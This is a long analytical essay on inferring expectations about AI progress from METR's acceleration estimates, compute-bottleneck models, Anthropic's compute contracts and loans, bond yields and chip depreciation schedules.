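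METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on AECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and then. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

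There are good reasons to treat these numbers as rough. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its reasons for attributing so much to AI, so outsiders cannot check the 80%. The benchmarks consist mostly of well-defined tasks. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

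On the other hand, outsiders may underestimate the pace because they see only released models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump in capabilities with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that explanation hard to defend and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Informed observers had expected less. For example, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026.

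METR's estimate changed one prominent forecast within days. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, tries to predict when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive, meaning AI so capable that an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected it soonest, gave a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10, reports that all the forecasters expected it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

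Their reasoning starts from the AI-driven part of METR's estimate. If AI caused 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, it alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given a chance of under 4% to a speed-up of that size by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues then tried several methods:

- They kept only the simulated futures from their old model that matched the 1.7. In these, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027.
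- They extended the recent trend in the quality of AI's research judgment, without assuming any further speed-up. This gave July or September 2027.
- They extended Anthropic employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. This gave mid-2028, although such reports may be too optimistic.

They could not establish why their model had been wrong, so the corrected version may have the same fault. The revision also relies heavily on METR's figures for one company. If the right acceleration is instead the factor of 1.4 for all developers, and AI caused half of the increase, AI has sped up progress by a factor of only 1.2, which is within the range Greenblatt had predicted.

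If Lifland and colleagues are right, contracts signed today for new capacity come too late to bring that date forward much, because the compute for a 2027 breakthrough is already running, under construction or available to rent. Commitments for 2029 or 2030 would then reveal something about what labs hope to do after AI takes over the research, but very little about when that happens.

### Whether compute still limits research

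Doubling the pace of AI progress requires far more than twice the research labor. Capabilities improve through larger training runs and better methods. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains that if the two normally contribute equally and training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. She uses a range of two to three times. Cotra is a METR employee but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted material.

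Better methods need both labor and experimental compute. If the two matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times as much labor. Good ideas also run out sooner when a lab finds them faster, so Cotra guesses that AI now has to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Employees informally estimate about twelve times. A July research note from METR (2026) put the requirement much lower, at about 3.5 times for a doubling of overall research progress.

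All these calculations give compute a large role, since they imply that most of the extra labor is wasted when compute is fixed. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula in which the pace of software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. With compute fixed, doubling the pace takes 3.5 times the labor, the same as in the July note. A lab whose researchers suddenly became that much more productive would have a strong incentive to buy more compute for them. If labor and compute rise by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the gain under this formula. Applying that share to METR's 80% makes AI responsible for about 44% of the acceleration, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half.

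Tadepalli and METR can both be right, because METR ruled out *training* compute as the explanation, while Tadepalli's argument concerns all the compute Anthropic uses for research. The rising research share in Anthropic's accounts is consistent with his argument but doesn't prove it.

The longer-running dispute is about what happens when AI labor becomes almost unlimited. Economists often describe two inputs that cannot fully replace each other with this formula:

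pace of progress = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is compute, L is labor, and both start at 1. ρ (rho) measures how easily one can substitute for the other. When ρ is below zero, even infinite labor cannot push the pace of progress above a ceiling, because some work needs machines. Epoch AI cited a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of −0.4, and argued that at this value an explosion of progress from software alone would soon fizzle out.

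Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, is a detailed reply. He accepts that a ρ of −0.4 would cap progress at about six times today's pace, but doubts that manufacturing estimates apply to AI research. His main arguments are:

- The estimates come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies about twofold, while the debate concerns increases of many thousandfold. They measure the effect of more workers, and say nothing about smarter or faster ones.
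- Over longer periods, firms reorganize to use whatever is plentiful, and estimates of ρ come out closer to zero. AI researchers might reorganize a lab in days or weeks.
- Research needs experiments, and better algorithms let a lab run more of them on the same machines.
- There are several routes to better AI, and some may need little compute. All of them would have to hit the bottleneck for progress to stall.

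A skeptic can object that only experiments close to the size of the largest models are useful. Davidson replies that labs could run fewer and fewer of these over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. He thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He put the chance of a software explosion despite the compute bottleneck at 10% to 40%, meaning that effective training compute grows at least 100,000-fold within a year on the same hardware.

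The 2026 evidence has little bearing on this dispute. The table uses the formula above to show how fast progress is when compute stays fixed and labor increases.

| ρ | Labor × 10 | Labor × 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 (manufacturing) | 2.4 | 4.9 | About 6 |
| −0.2 (Davidson's lower bound) | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | None |

If Anthropic's researchers are now about ten times as productive and its methods are improving two to three times as fast, only the top row looks doubtful. The other rows differ by less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate, and would diverge widely only if labor increased much more than any lab has reported. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

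Models also differ on whether progress depends on the growth of compute or on its amount, which matters more in practice to a forecaster reading contracts. In Whitfill and colleagues' formula, a lab whose research compute stops growing eventually stops improving. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a model in which the amount of compute sets the pace of research, and better AI makes the same machines more productive. Quadrupling research compute doubles the pace. Over the period the paper studies, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, research becomes ten times as fast.

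In Gan's baseline, compute doubles every six months and the period lasts 18 months. Solving his equations gives about 22 months if compute doubles every 12 months, and about 32 if it does not grow. In Whitfill and colleagues' formula, halving compute growth would stretch 18 months of progress to 36, and stopping growth would put most of that progress out of reach. Gan chose his numbers to illustrate a scenario rather than to fit data, so the comparison shows only how much the delay depends on AI's contribution to research. A slump in compute contracts would delay advanced AI by months if AI does a large part of the research, and possibly by years if it does not.

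Whitfill has since studied this problem in a paper with eight other economists on how AI might speed up AI research. METR (2026) describes the paper's aim as finding out whether to expect capabilities to accelerate.

A lab that suddenly lost many of its machines would provide a better test than any of these models, and a Chinese lab may soon be in that position. Chinese labs have been using Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, but since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power. *The Business Times* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to these overseas chips.

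If each release brings a similar gain, doubling the interval halves the pace. In Gan's model, losing three-quarters of its research compute would slow a lab by the same amount. The report describes what people with a stake in the rule expect, and Moonshot also faces a US crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Even so, a lab that can rent AI agents as good as its own apparently expects a chip shortage to slow it down a lot. Moonshot's 2027 release dates will show whether it was right.

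## What contract length and loan terms say about expectations

Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon until April 2036, and some of its other commitments run to 2045. Few people confidently forecast AI that far ahead, so such a long contract seems to be rare evidence of what a lab privately expects.

A ten-year contract suggests that the lab expects to need the compute for most of that time, but the length may also reflect the supplier's demands. A supplier that has to borrow before it can build wants a customer who will pay until the loan is repaid, and a lab that badly needs the first two years of compute may accept the other eight to get them.

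A ten-year contract may show only that a lab expects two good years. Suppose a lab agrees to pay $1 a year for ten years, and the capacity earns $5 in each of the first two. The lab has then earned enough to cover the whole contract, even if the machines sit idle for the remaining eight years. Anthropic may be close to this position. In the first half of 2026 it earned nearly $7 for each dollar it spent on serving customers, though that spending excludes research.

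The terms of Anthropic's deals mostly support this second reading. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic leases its Google chips for five years. Fluidstack, a cloud company that rents data centers for Anthropic's use, has an initial ten-year lease at one site, Lake Mariner, with two options to extend it by five years. A building stays useful for longer than the chips inside it, which can explain why its lease is twice as long. Anthropic's views about AI can't explain the difference, because both leases serve the same expansion.

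A long contract can be a weak sign that the supplier doubts compute will stay scarce. A supplier that was sure of scarcity could sign for a few months at a time and raise its price at each renewal. SpaceX, which already had machines running, asked for a 90-day exit. Suppliers that still have to build have less freedom to keep contracts short, because their lenders want to see committed rental income first.

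These contract lengths and loan terms don't show when AI will improve. A lab would sign a ten-year lease if that were the only way to get a building in 2027, whether it expected human-level systems in 2028 or in 2034.

### How much to order when demand is uncertain

A buyer's forecast affects the size of an order more directly than it affects the order's length. Operations researchers have a standard rule for choosing the size, which they usually explain with a newspaper seller who must decide each morning how many papers to buy.

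Say that a unit of compute costs c to reserve, brings in p if customers turn out to need it, and can be resold for s if they don't. One more unit gains p − c if demand is high enough to use it and loses c − s otherwise. The lab should keep buying until the two balance, which happens when

chance that demand falls short of the order = (p − c) / (p − s)

With p = 2, c = 1 and s = 0, the lab orders enough compute for the median (50th percentile) of its forecast. If it can resell unused compute at half its cost (s = 0.5), it orders enough for the 67th percentile. The forecast is the same in both cases, but the lab orders more in the second because it loses less on unused compute.

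The risk of bankruptcy, by contrast, is a reason to order less. The rule treats a loss of $100 as twice as bad as a loss of $50, but a lab that runs out of cash also loses all its future profits. The table shows the best order for a lab that thinks demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units, with p = 2 and c = 1 in every row.

| What the lab faces | Best order | Chance that demand falls short |
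|---|---|---|
| No resale value | 50 | 50% |
| Resale at half of cost | 67 | 67% |
| No resale value, 10 in cash, bankruptcy forfeits 100 | 25 | 25% |
| No resale value, 50 in cash, bankruptcy forfeits 100 | 50 | 50% |

In the third row, at an order of 25, one more unit has a 75% chance of earning 1 and a 25% chance of losing 1, for an expected gain of 0.5. It also raises the chance of bankruptcy by half a percentage point, which adds an expected loss of 0.5 (0.5% of 100), so the lab stops there. In the last row, the lab has enough cash to survive even if nobody buys anything, so bankruptcy risk no longer affects its order.

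An outsider cannot infer a lab's demand forecast from its order alone. All four labs in the table have identical beliefs about demand, yet the largest order is more than two and a half times the smallest.

In the table, raising cash from 10 to 50 doubles the order with no change in forecast, so growth in Anthropic's orders may reflect more cash as well as more optimism. Its purchase commitments and unstarted leases grew from about $105 billion at the end of 2025 to $900.9 billion in November 2026, and the company certainly became richer over that period. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that it had raised $141 billion and spent very little of it. Sean finds that, counting undrawn credit, it could cover about 2.1 times what it owed over the following year, even before the share sale.

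Amodei's rule of planning near the 10th percentile shows how strong the fear of bankruptcy can be. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned about $1.72 for each dollar of compute. Under the simple formula, with p = 1.72, c = 1 and no resale value, the lab would buy up to the 42nd percentile of its forecast. The comparison is loose because research compute earns revenue later, through the next model, but the gap between the 10th and 42nd percentiles is large.

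### Amodei's case for buying less

Amodei explained this trade-off more fully on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Dwarkesh Patel asked him why a company that predicted AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel laureates by late 2026 or early 2027 was buying compute more cautiously than its competitors.

Amodei said he was confident about the technology but unsure about the revenue. He had a hunch that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one to three years, and he put the chance of it existing within ten years at 95% or more. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later, or possibly as many as five, because new drugs, for example, would still need factories and regulatory approval. But Anthropic has to reserve data centers a year or two before it uses them.

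He gave the example of Anthropic, whose annualized revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion at the start of 2026. On that trend, it would reach $100 billion by the close of 2026 and ten times that a year later. A lab that trusted the trend would order $1 trillion of compute per year from the end of 2027, or $5 trillion over a five-year contract. But if revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, "there's no hedge on earth that could stop me from going bankrupt." At a shortfall of $200 billion a year, the cash Anthropic had in September 2026 would last about eight months. Revenue would cover a tenth of the annual bill if growth ran a year late, and a quarter if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold.

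Patel had several replies:

- An actual country of geniuses would be worth $5 trillion of compute even if existing companies were slow to hire it. The geniuses could start their own companies, or work on improving AI.
- If a competitor buys $1 trillion of compute a year, a lab with $300 billion falls behind. Amodei granted "some gain" from the larger sum, but said the competitor might go bankrupt before it could enjoy it.
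- Human wages come to something like $50 trillion a year, so even Amodei's slowest scenario seems to call for far more compute than Anthropic was ordering. Amodei answered for the industry as a whole. He expected it to build 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and to triple that every year, reaching about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt a year, that is $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion.
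- Anthropic's caution would suit someone who thought trillions in revenue were ten years away. Amodei rejected that view and said he found it hard to imagine that AI revenue would not reach trillions before 2030.

The months since have mostly supported Amodei on the trillion dollars, though not on the 10th percentile. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $47 billion by May, compared with about $25 billion at a steady tenfold pace. Growth then slowed to 47% a quarter. If that rate holds, annualized revenue will be around $570 billion at the end of 2027, and a lab that had ordered $1 trillion a year of compute would be in serious trouble. However, Anthropic clearly bought too little compute for 2026, since it spent $5.0 billion on expensive short-term compute in the third quarter alone. The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* notes that revenue projections for both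 Anthropic and OpenAI have consistently been too low, and suggests that the labs may be deliberately understating them.

Another objection is that a lab can limit its losses by reselling compute it doesn't need. While chips are scarce, the resale price s is close to the cost c, and the rule recommends a very large order. But if one lab's sales slumped, its rivals' sales would probably slump too, so resale prices would fall just when the lab needed to resell.

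If Amodei is right, a lab that expects powerful AI soon is almost as likely to place a modest order as one that doesn't, so forecasters should not count modest orders against short timelines. This is why Patel's last point remains a problem for anyone using contracts as evidence. Contracts would then reflect what a lab expects to earn, heavily discounted for the risk of ruin. Anthropic's prospectus is more direct about the company's expectations. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that the core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

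### The loans behind Anthropic's chips and buildings

Lenders risk their own money on a forecast, and their interest rates are easier to interpret than the length of a lease. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt behind a $50 billion expansion that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors arranged much of the money before that revenue grew rapidly.

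The largest part is the $34.5 billion debt of the company that buys Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The lenders, who fall into three classes, pay out the money in stages for more than a gigawatt of chips, and Anthropic's rent repays them.

| Class | Amount | Interest rate | Position if Anthropic stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | US Treasury yield plus 1 percentage point | Repaid ahead of B, with Broadcom's guarantee |
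| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Repaid ahead of B, with Broadcom's guarantee |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Repaid after A1 and A2, with no guarantee |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. If a sale doesn't raise enough to repay the A1 and A2 lenders, Broadcom pays them the difference, up to a reported $29 billion. Bloomberg reported in June that Atlas SP, a lending firm owned by Apollo, had put in a further $0.8 billion as the owner of the company. That money and class B absorb the first losses, so at the outset the senior lenders would need money from Broadcom only if the chips sold for less than about 85% of their price.

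Class B is the best evidence of what lenders think of Anthropic itself. Its rate is 2.75 percentage points above A2's. If lenders cared only about average returns and expected to lose everything in a default, the gap would imply a default risk of about 2.5% a year, or 12% over five years. If they expected to recover half, the implied risk would be about 5% a year, or 23% over five. These estimates are probably too high, since lenders also charge for taking risk and for holding debt that is hard to sell. The lenders evidently think Anthropic will probably keep paying its rent until the early 2030s.

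Loan rates reflect how likely lenders think Anthropic is to survive, which separates only the worst outcomes from the rest. A class B lender earns 8.5% whether Anthropic's revenue doubles or grows a hundredfold. Lenders do equally well whether AI becomes a profitable but ordinary software industry or automates research, so their rates don't show which of the two they expect.

The data centers are financed in a similar way. Companies set up for five sites borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, which Fluidstack will rent for Anthropic. Google has agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At Lake Mariner, for example, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy shares in the developer, TeraWulf. The interest rate on Lake Mariner's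 $3.2 billion of debt is 7.75%, compared with 5.75% on the chip debt that Broadcom backs. Epoch AI suggests that lenders are charging for possible construction delays and for the limits on Google's support, which starts only when the lease does. The higher rate therefore need not mean that lenders have less confidence in AI.

### What guarantees and suppliers' stakes hide

A lender with a guarantee is mostly judging the guarantor. Meta gave similar protection to the lenders behind its Hyperion data center in Louisiana, and their bonds traded at about the level of Meta's own debt. So lenders of $30 billion of the $34.5 billion are trusting Broadcom, and only the other 13% depends on Anthropic and the resale value of the chips. Epoch AI points out that the 2.75-point gap between A2 and B overstates what the guarantee is worth, because A2 lenders also get their money back first.

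In October, Broadcom supported a smaller share of the financing. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, a Reuters story, describes a second, larger purchase of Broadcom equipment for Anthropic. Broadcom supports the senior loans, about $43.5 billion or 69% of the total, compared with 87% in June. If nobody guarantees the other $19.5 billion, investors accepted more than four times as much unprotected exposure as they had less than five months earlier. The companies did not publish the interest rate those investors receive, which would be very useful to know.

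Broadcom's guarantee is also a kind of forecast, since the company knows the market for its chips better than a bank does and could lose up to $29 billion on the June deal. But Broadcom earns money on every chip it sells, so it can accept odds that a neutral insurer would refuse. The guarantee is also weakest when lenders need it most, because if Anthropic failed due to a collapse in demand for AI, the chips would fetch little and Broadcom's own sales would be falling. Moody's, the credit rating agency, has warned that the risk would grow if Broadcom backed several such deals in a short time. Broadcom may well do so, since Apollo (2026) announced the June deal as the start of a platform for more than 20 gigawatts, which at the same price per gigawatt could mean debt of up to about $700 billion.

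Suppliers' investments in their own customers cause a similar problem. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of a lab's shares, and the lab spends all of it on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chipmaker has spent $4 billion on net, so it breaks even if the shares lose 60% of their value. An outside investor who paid $10 billion for the same shares would lose $6 billion. The chipmaker therefore needs much less confidence in the lab to invest. Equipment makers financed their telecom customers on similar logic before the crash of 2001.

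The discount shrinks when chips are scarce. If another customer would have paid $10 billion in cash for the same chips, the chipmaker has given up the full $10 billion by taking shares instead. Compute was in short supply in November 2026, so the $26.0 billion of Anthropic shares that its suppliers and others bought privately that month is fairly good evidence of what they believe. The same purchases during a glut would be much weaker evidence. Even during a shortage, a supplier may invest partly to keep a customer from buying from rival suppliers.

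### Interest rates as a forecast of AI

Bond markets are a more independent source of evidence than the suppliers, since most people who buy government bonds have no stake in AI. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that bond yields should reveal what investors expect about transformative AI, which they define as technology that pushes world economic growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction.

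Their reasoning is that people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. With fewer savings on offer, borrowers have to pay more for them. A standard textbook formula for the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) captures both effects:

r = ρ + x + γ × g

Here ρ is people's impatience, x is the yearly risk of extinction, g is consumption growth, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With ρ = 1%, γ = 1 and no extinction risk, the rate is 3% at 2% growth and 31% at 30% growth.

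Chow and colleagues found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real interest rates. They used data on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and inflation forecasts for 89 countries. In an earlier post, they had concluded that because 30- to 50-year real rates were low, either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong about it.

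Rates have risen since, but not by much. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview from the end of March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. He concluded that market prices did not imply strong confidence in another industrial revolution soon, and added that growth of 5% a year would be hard to detect in interest rates.

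The formula supports his caution. Suppose growth would jump from 2% to 30% in 20 years if transformative AI arrived then, and would otherwise stay at 2%. If investors were certain of its arrival, a 30-year real yield would be about 12%. If they gave it a 50% chance, the yield would be about 5.1%. A 10% chance would give a yield of 3.3%, compared with 3% if they gave it no chance. The difference is small because an extra dollar would be worth little to investors in the rich future, so the bond's price depends mostly on the future without AI. The 2.75% yield is therefore strong evidence that investors do not see transformative AI by the mid-2040s as the most likely outcome, but almost no evidence on whether they give it a 1% or a 10% chance.

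Some economists doubt the formula. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can mean different things. Growth might bring more of the goods people already buy, or it might bring goods that nobody can buy today, such as a cure for a fatal disease, which would be a good reason to save. Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models an effect that, like Chow and colleagues', raises interest rates. If the wealthy will control more of the AI workforce when it arrives, households compete to build up wealth beforehand, and rates rise substantially. If he is right, today's modest rates are stronger evidence that investors do not expect transformative AI soon.

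*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how yields change when major AI models are released. The latest version, from July 2026, covers 30 release dates of models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term Treasury yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. On the simple theory, good news about AI should have raised yields.

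To see whether chance could explain the pattern, they compared it with 5,000 sets of random dates. Within 15 trading days of a release, a fall as large as the real one occurred about 4% of the time, after correcting for testing many bonds. Over 30 days the figure was 13%, too high to rule out chance.

The same kind of formula implies that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, good or bad, by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi list explanations that don't require such pessimism. The gains from AI may go to wealthy households that save a lot, whose savings push yields down. Or investors may think that AI will improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with two economists who proposed the government-finance explanation,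 also argues that yields can fall without investors lowering their expectations for growth.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2025) gives the best reason for caution. Björkegren added models that anyone can download to the analysis, for a total of 47 releases. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by roughly as much around open ones, so the overall effect was about zero. He also calculated that, under the original estimates, the releases of 2023 and 2024 together would have cut long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points and the yearly chance of "bliss or doom" by 3 points. Investors would already have had to put that chance above 3% a year, which is hard to believe. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, he found no meaningful difference between releases that moved Metaculus forecasts earlier and those that moved them later. Neither study gives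 a date for advanced AI, and their results conflict on whether investors respond to faster progress at all.

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start from spending instead. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $381 billion in 2025, and Wachter and Wachter estimate that they will invest $1.09 trillion in 2027. They calculate that AI productivity would have to increase about 2.7-fold for that spending to break even. They then allow for further jumps of the same size, each with a 50% chance of happening in a given year over a two-year window. Their scenarios add between 5 and 58 percentage points to total economic growth by 2030. Yet the safe interest rate in their model rises by only about half a percentage point, because the uncertainty also makes investors want safe assets. If that is right, bond yields could stay near 3%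 even while investors expect a great deal from AI.

Their method has the same weakness as inferring expectations from contracts, because it assumes that companies invest only when they expect a profit, and never out of fear of their rivals.

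## What the depreciation of AI chips can show

If Anthropic stopped paying rent on its Google chips, its lenders would have to rely partly on selling the chips, so the lenders' losses would depend on how fast AI chips lose value. Chips lose value partly because better ones come out. When a new generation does twice the work for the same money, buyers won't pay the old price for the previous one. Depreciation might therefore show how fast the industry expects hardware to improve, and better hardware lets a lab do more research on the same budget.

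People use "depreciation" for three things. In a company's accounts, it is a schedule that spreads the cost of a machine over its useful life, the number of years the company expects to use it. In the market, it is the fall in the price at which an owner could sell or rent out the machine. Others use it to mean physical failure, or how long a chip runs before it breaks. A chip can have no value left in the accounts and still rent for its original price, or work perfectly and be almost worthless on the market.

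The depreciation schedule has a large effect on reported profit, even though the machine and the cash paid for it stay the same. A chip system that costs $40,000 depreciates by about $0.76 an hour over six years (52,560 hours) and $1.52 an hour over three. An owner who rents it out around the clock for $2 an hour reports a profit of $1.24 an hour on the six-year schedule and $0.48 on the three-year schedule, before electricity, building and interest costs.

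CTech's *The AI spending surge has a catch* (2026) reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta recorded $41.6 billion of depreciation in the first quarter of 2026, 37% more than a year earlier. Their capital spending rose 70%, to $133 billion. Most of the difference between spending and depreciation will reduce profits in later years, whatever useful lives the companies choose for their equipment. Depreciation doesn't use cash, but if profits fall, investors may press the companies to spend less, which would leave labs with less compute to rent.

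### The useful lives companies report

Sean (2026), in *GPU Depreciation Explained*, collected the figures from the latest annual reports as of October 2026.

| Company | Useful life of servers | Latest change | Effect the company disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Six years, or five for some | Cut some from six to five in January 2025 | $1.4 billion more depreciation in 2025 |
| Meta | 5 to 5.5 years | Raised most to 5.5 in January 2025 | $2.92 billion less depreciation in 2025 |
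| Alphabet | Generally six years | None in its 2025 report | None |
| Microsoft | Two to six years | None in its report for the year to June 2026 | None |
| CoreWeave | Six years | Raised from five to six in January 2023 | $20 million less in expenses in 2023 |

None of these companies gives a separate useful life for AI chips. They report servers and network equipment together, so the figures also cover ordinary machines that store files and run websites.

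On the same day, Amazon shortened the period over which it depreciates servers and Meta lengthened its own. Amazon cited the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. It also took a charge of about $920 million on equipment it had decided to retire early, according to *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026). Meta had already gone from four years to five in two steps during 2022, as The Stack reports. Its finance chief, Susan Li, described the latest extension as an efficiency gain, according to *Meta accounting move on AI servers to boost profit this year* (The Star, 2025). But Computer Weekly quotes her on another occasion saying that Meta had no plans to extend server lives, because new GPU servers performed so much better that it wanted the latest ones in its data centers.

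Behind the Balance Sheet, an investment newsletter, found it hard to reconcile Meta's $2.9 billion gain from adding six months to the useful life of its equipment with Amazon's much smaller loss from removing twelve, since Amazon spends more. One reason for the difference is that Amazon shortened the life of only some of its equipment. Another is that a change in useful life affects only the cost not yet depreciated. Extending the life of a new $40,000 machine from 5 years to 5.5 cuts the yearly charge by 9%, from $8,000 to about $7,270. After four years, the same machine has $8,000 left to charge, and the extension spreads that over 18 months instead of 12, which cuts the yearly charge by a third. An extension therefore raises profit most at a company with many older machines.

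The 2026 changes had little to do with AI chips. Meta decided to run some non-AI servers for seven years because memory chips were scarce. Microsoft (2026) told analysts in July that it was extending the useful lives of its data centers and offices from 15 years to 25, citing its operating history.

Microsoft's change affects estimates of future compute based on its capital spending. The company counts a lease as capital spending only if it is a "finance lease", usually one that covers at least about three-quarters of the building's life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so the same lease no longer counts. Microsoft lowered its expected capital spending for 2026 to about $175 billion solely because of this. The change probably also explains part of the third-quarter fall in its spending on buildings and other long-lived assets, which could otherwise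 look like less construction for 2028. It does not explain why total spending fell short of the $50 billion forecast, because that forecast already allowed for it.

### What a rental price implies about better chips

Market prices offer a more direct way to estimate how fast investors expect hardware to improve. Consider an investor who buys a machine, rents it out for a year and then sells it. The money tied up in the machine has a cost, the machine wears a little, and its market price changes. If investors compete, a year's rent after running costs should just cover all three:

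R = P × (r + w − g)

R is the yearly rent, P the purchase price, r the interest rate, w the share of the machine's value lost to wear, and g the expected yearly change in its price. For chips, g is usually negative, which raises the rent. An investor who expects a machine to lose half its value within a year has to charge more rent now than one who expects it to keep its value.

The table applies the formula to a $40,000 system with an interest rate of 10% and wear of 1%. It assumes that an old machine's price falls in proportion to the gain in compute per dollar.

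| Expected yearly gain in compute per dollar | Expected change in the machine's price | Rent per hour, after running costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $0.50 |
| 30% | −23% | $1.56 |
| 100% | −50% | $2.79 |

The same calculation works in reverse, from the rental price to the fall in price that investors expect. If the system rents for $2 an hour after running costs, it earns $17,520 a year, or about 44% of its price. Interest and wear account for 11 percentage points of that. The other 33 points are the expected yearly fall in price, which corresponds to about 49% more compute per dollar every year.

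The answer is sensitive to the inputs. If investors want a 15% return instead of 10%, the same rent implies a yearly gain of 38%. If they want 10% but can rent the machine out for only 80% of the hours, the gain is 32%. Outsiders rarely know either number well, or what a large buyer actually paid for its chips.

Comparing the prices of contracts of different lengths provides a check that doesn't require the purchase price. If everyone expects rents to fall 23% a year, a four-year contract at a fixed rate should cost nearly 30% less per hour than a one-year contract. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes price indices for terms ranging from on-demand rental to five years, but only the one-year series for the H100 is free.

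Both methods measure what investors believe, and those beliefs can be badly wrong. According to SemiAnalysis, most of the industry expected H100 rents to drop a lot once Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived in volume. But the price of a one-year contract rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. A shortage also makes the formula unreliable, because owners can charge more than their costs until enough competing capacity is built. An analyst who applied the formula to those rents would mistake part of the owners' extra profit for an expectation of much better chips.

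### The dispute over six years

The investor Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, began a public campaign against the companies' depreciation schedules in November 2025. According to *The Useful Life Question*, he accused Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle of understating depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He estimated that this would inflate Oracle's 2028 earnings by 26.9% and Meta's by 20.8%. His main argument was that Nvidia's chips have product cycles of two to three years, so companies can't plausibly count on using them for five or six.

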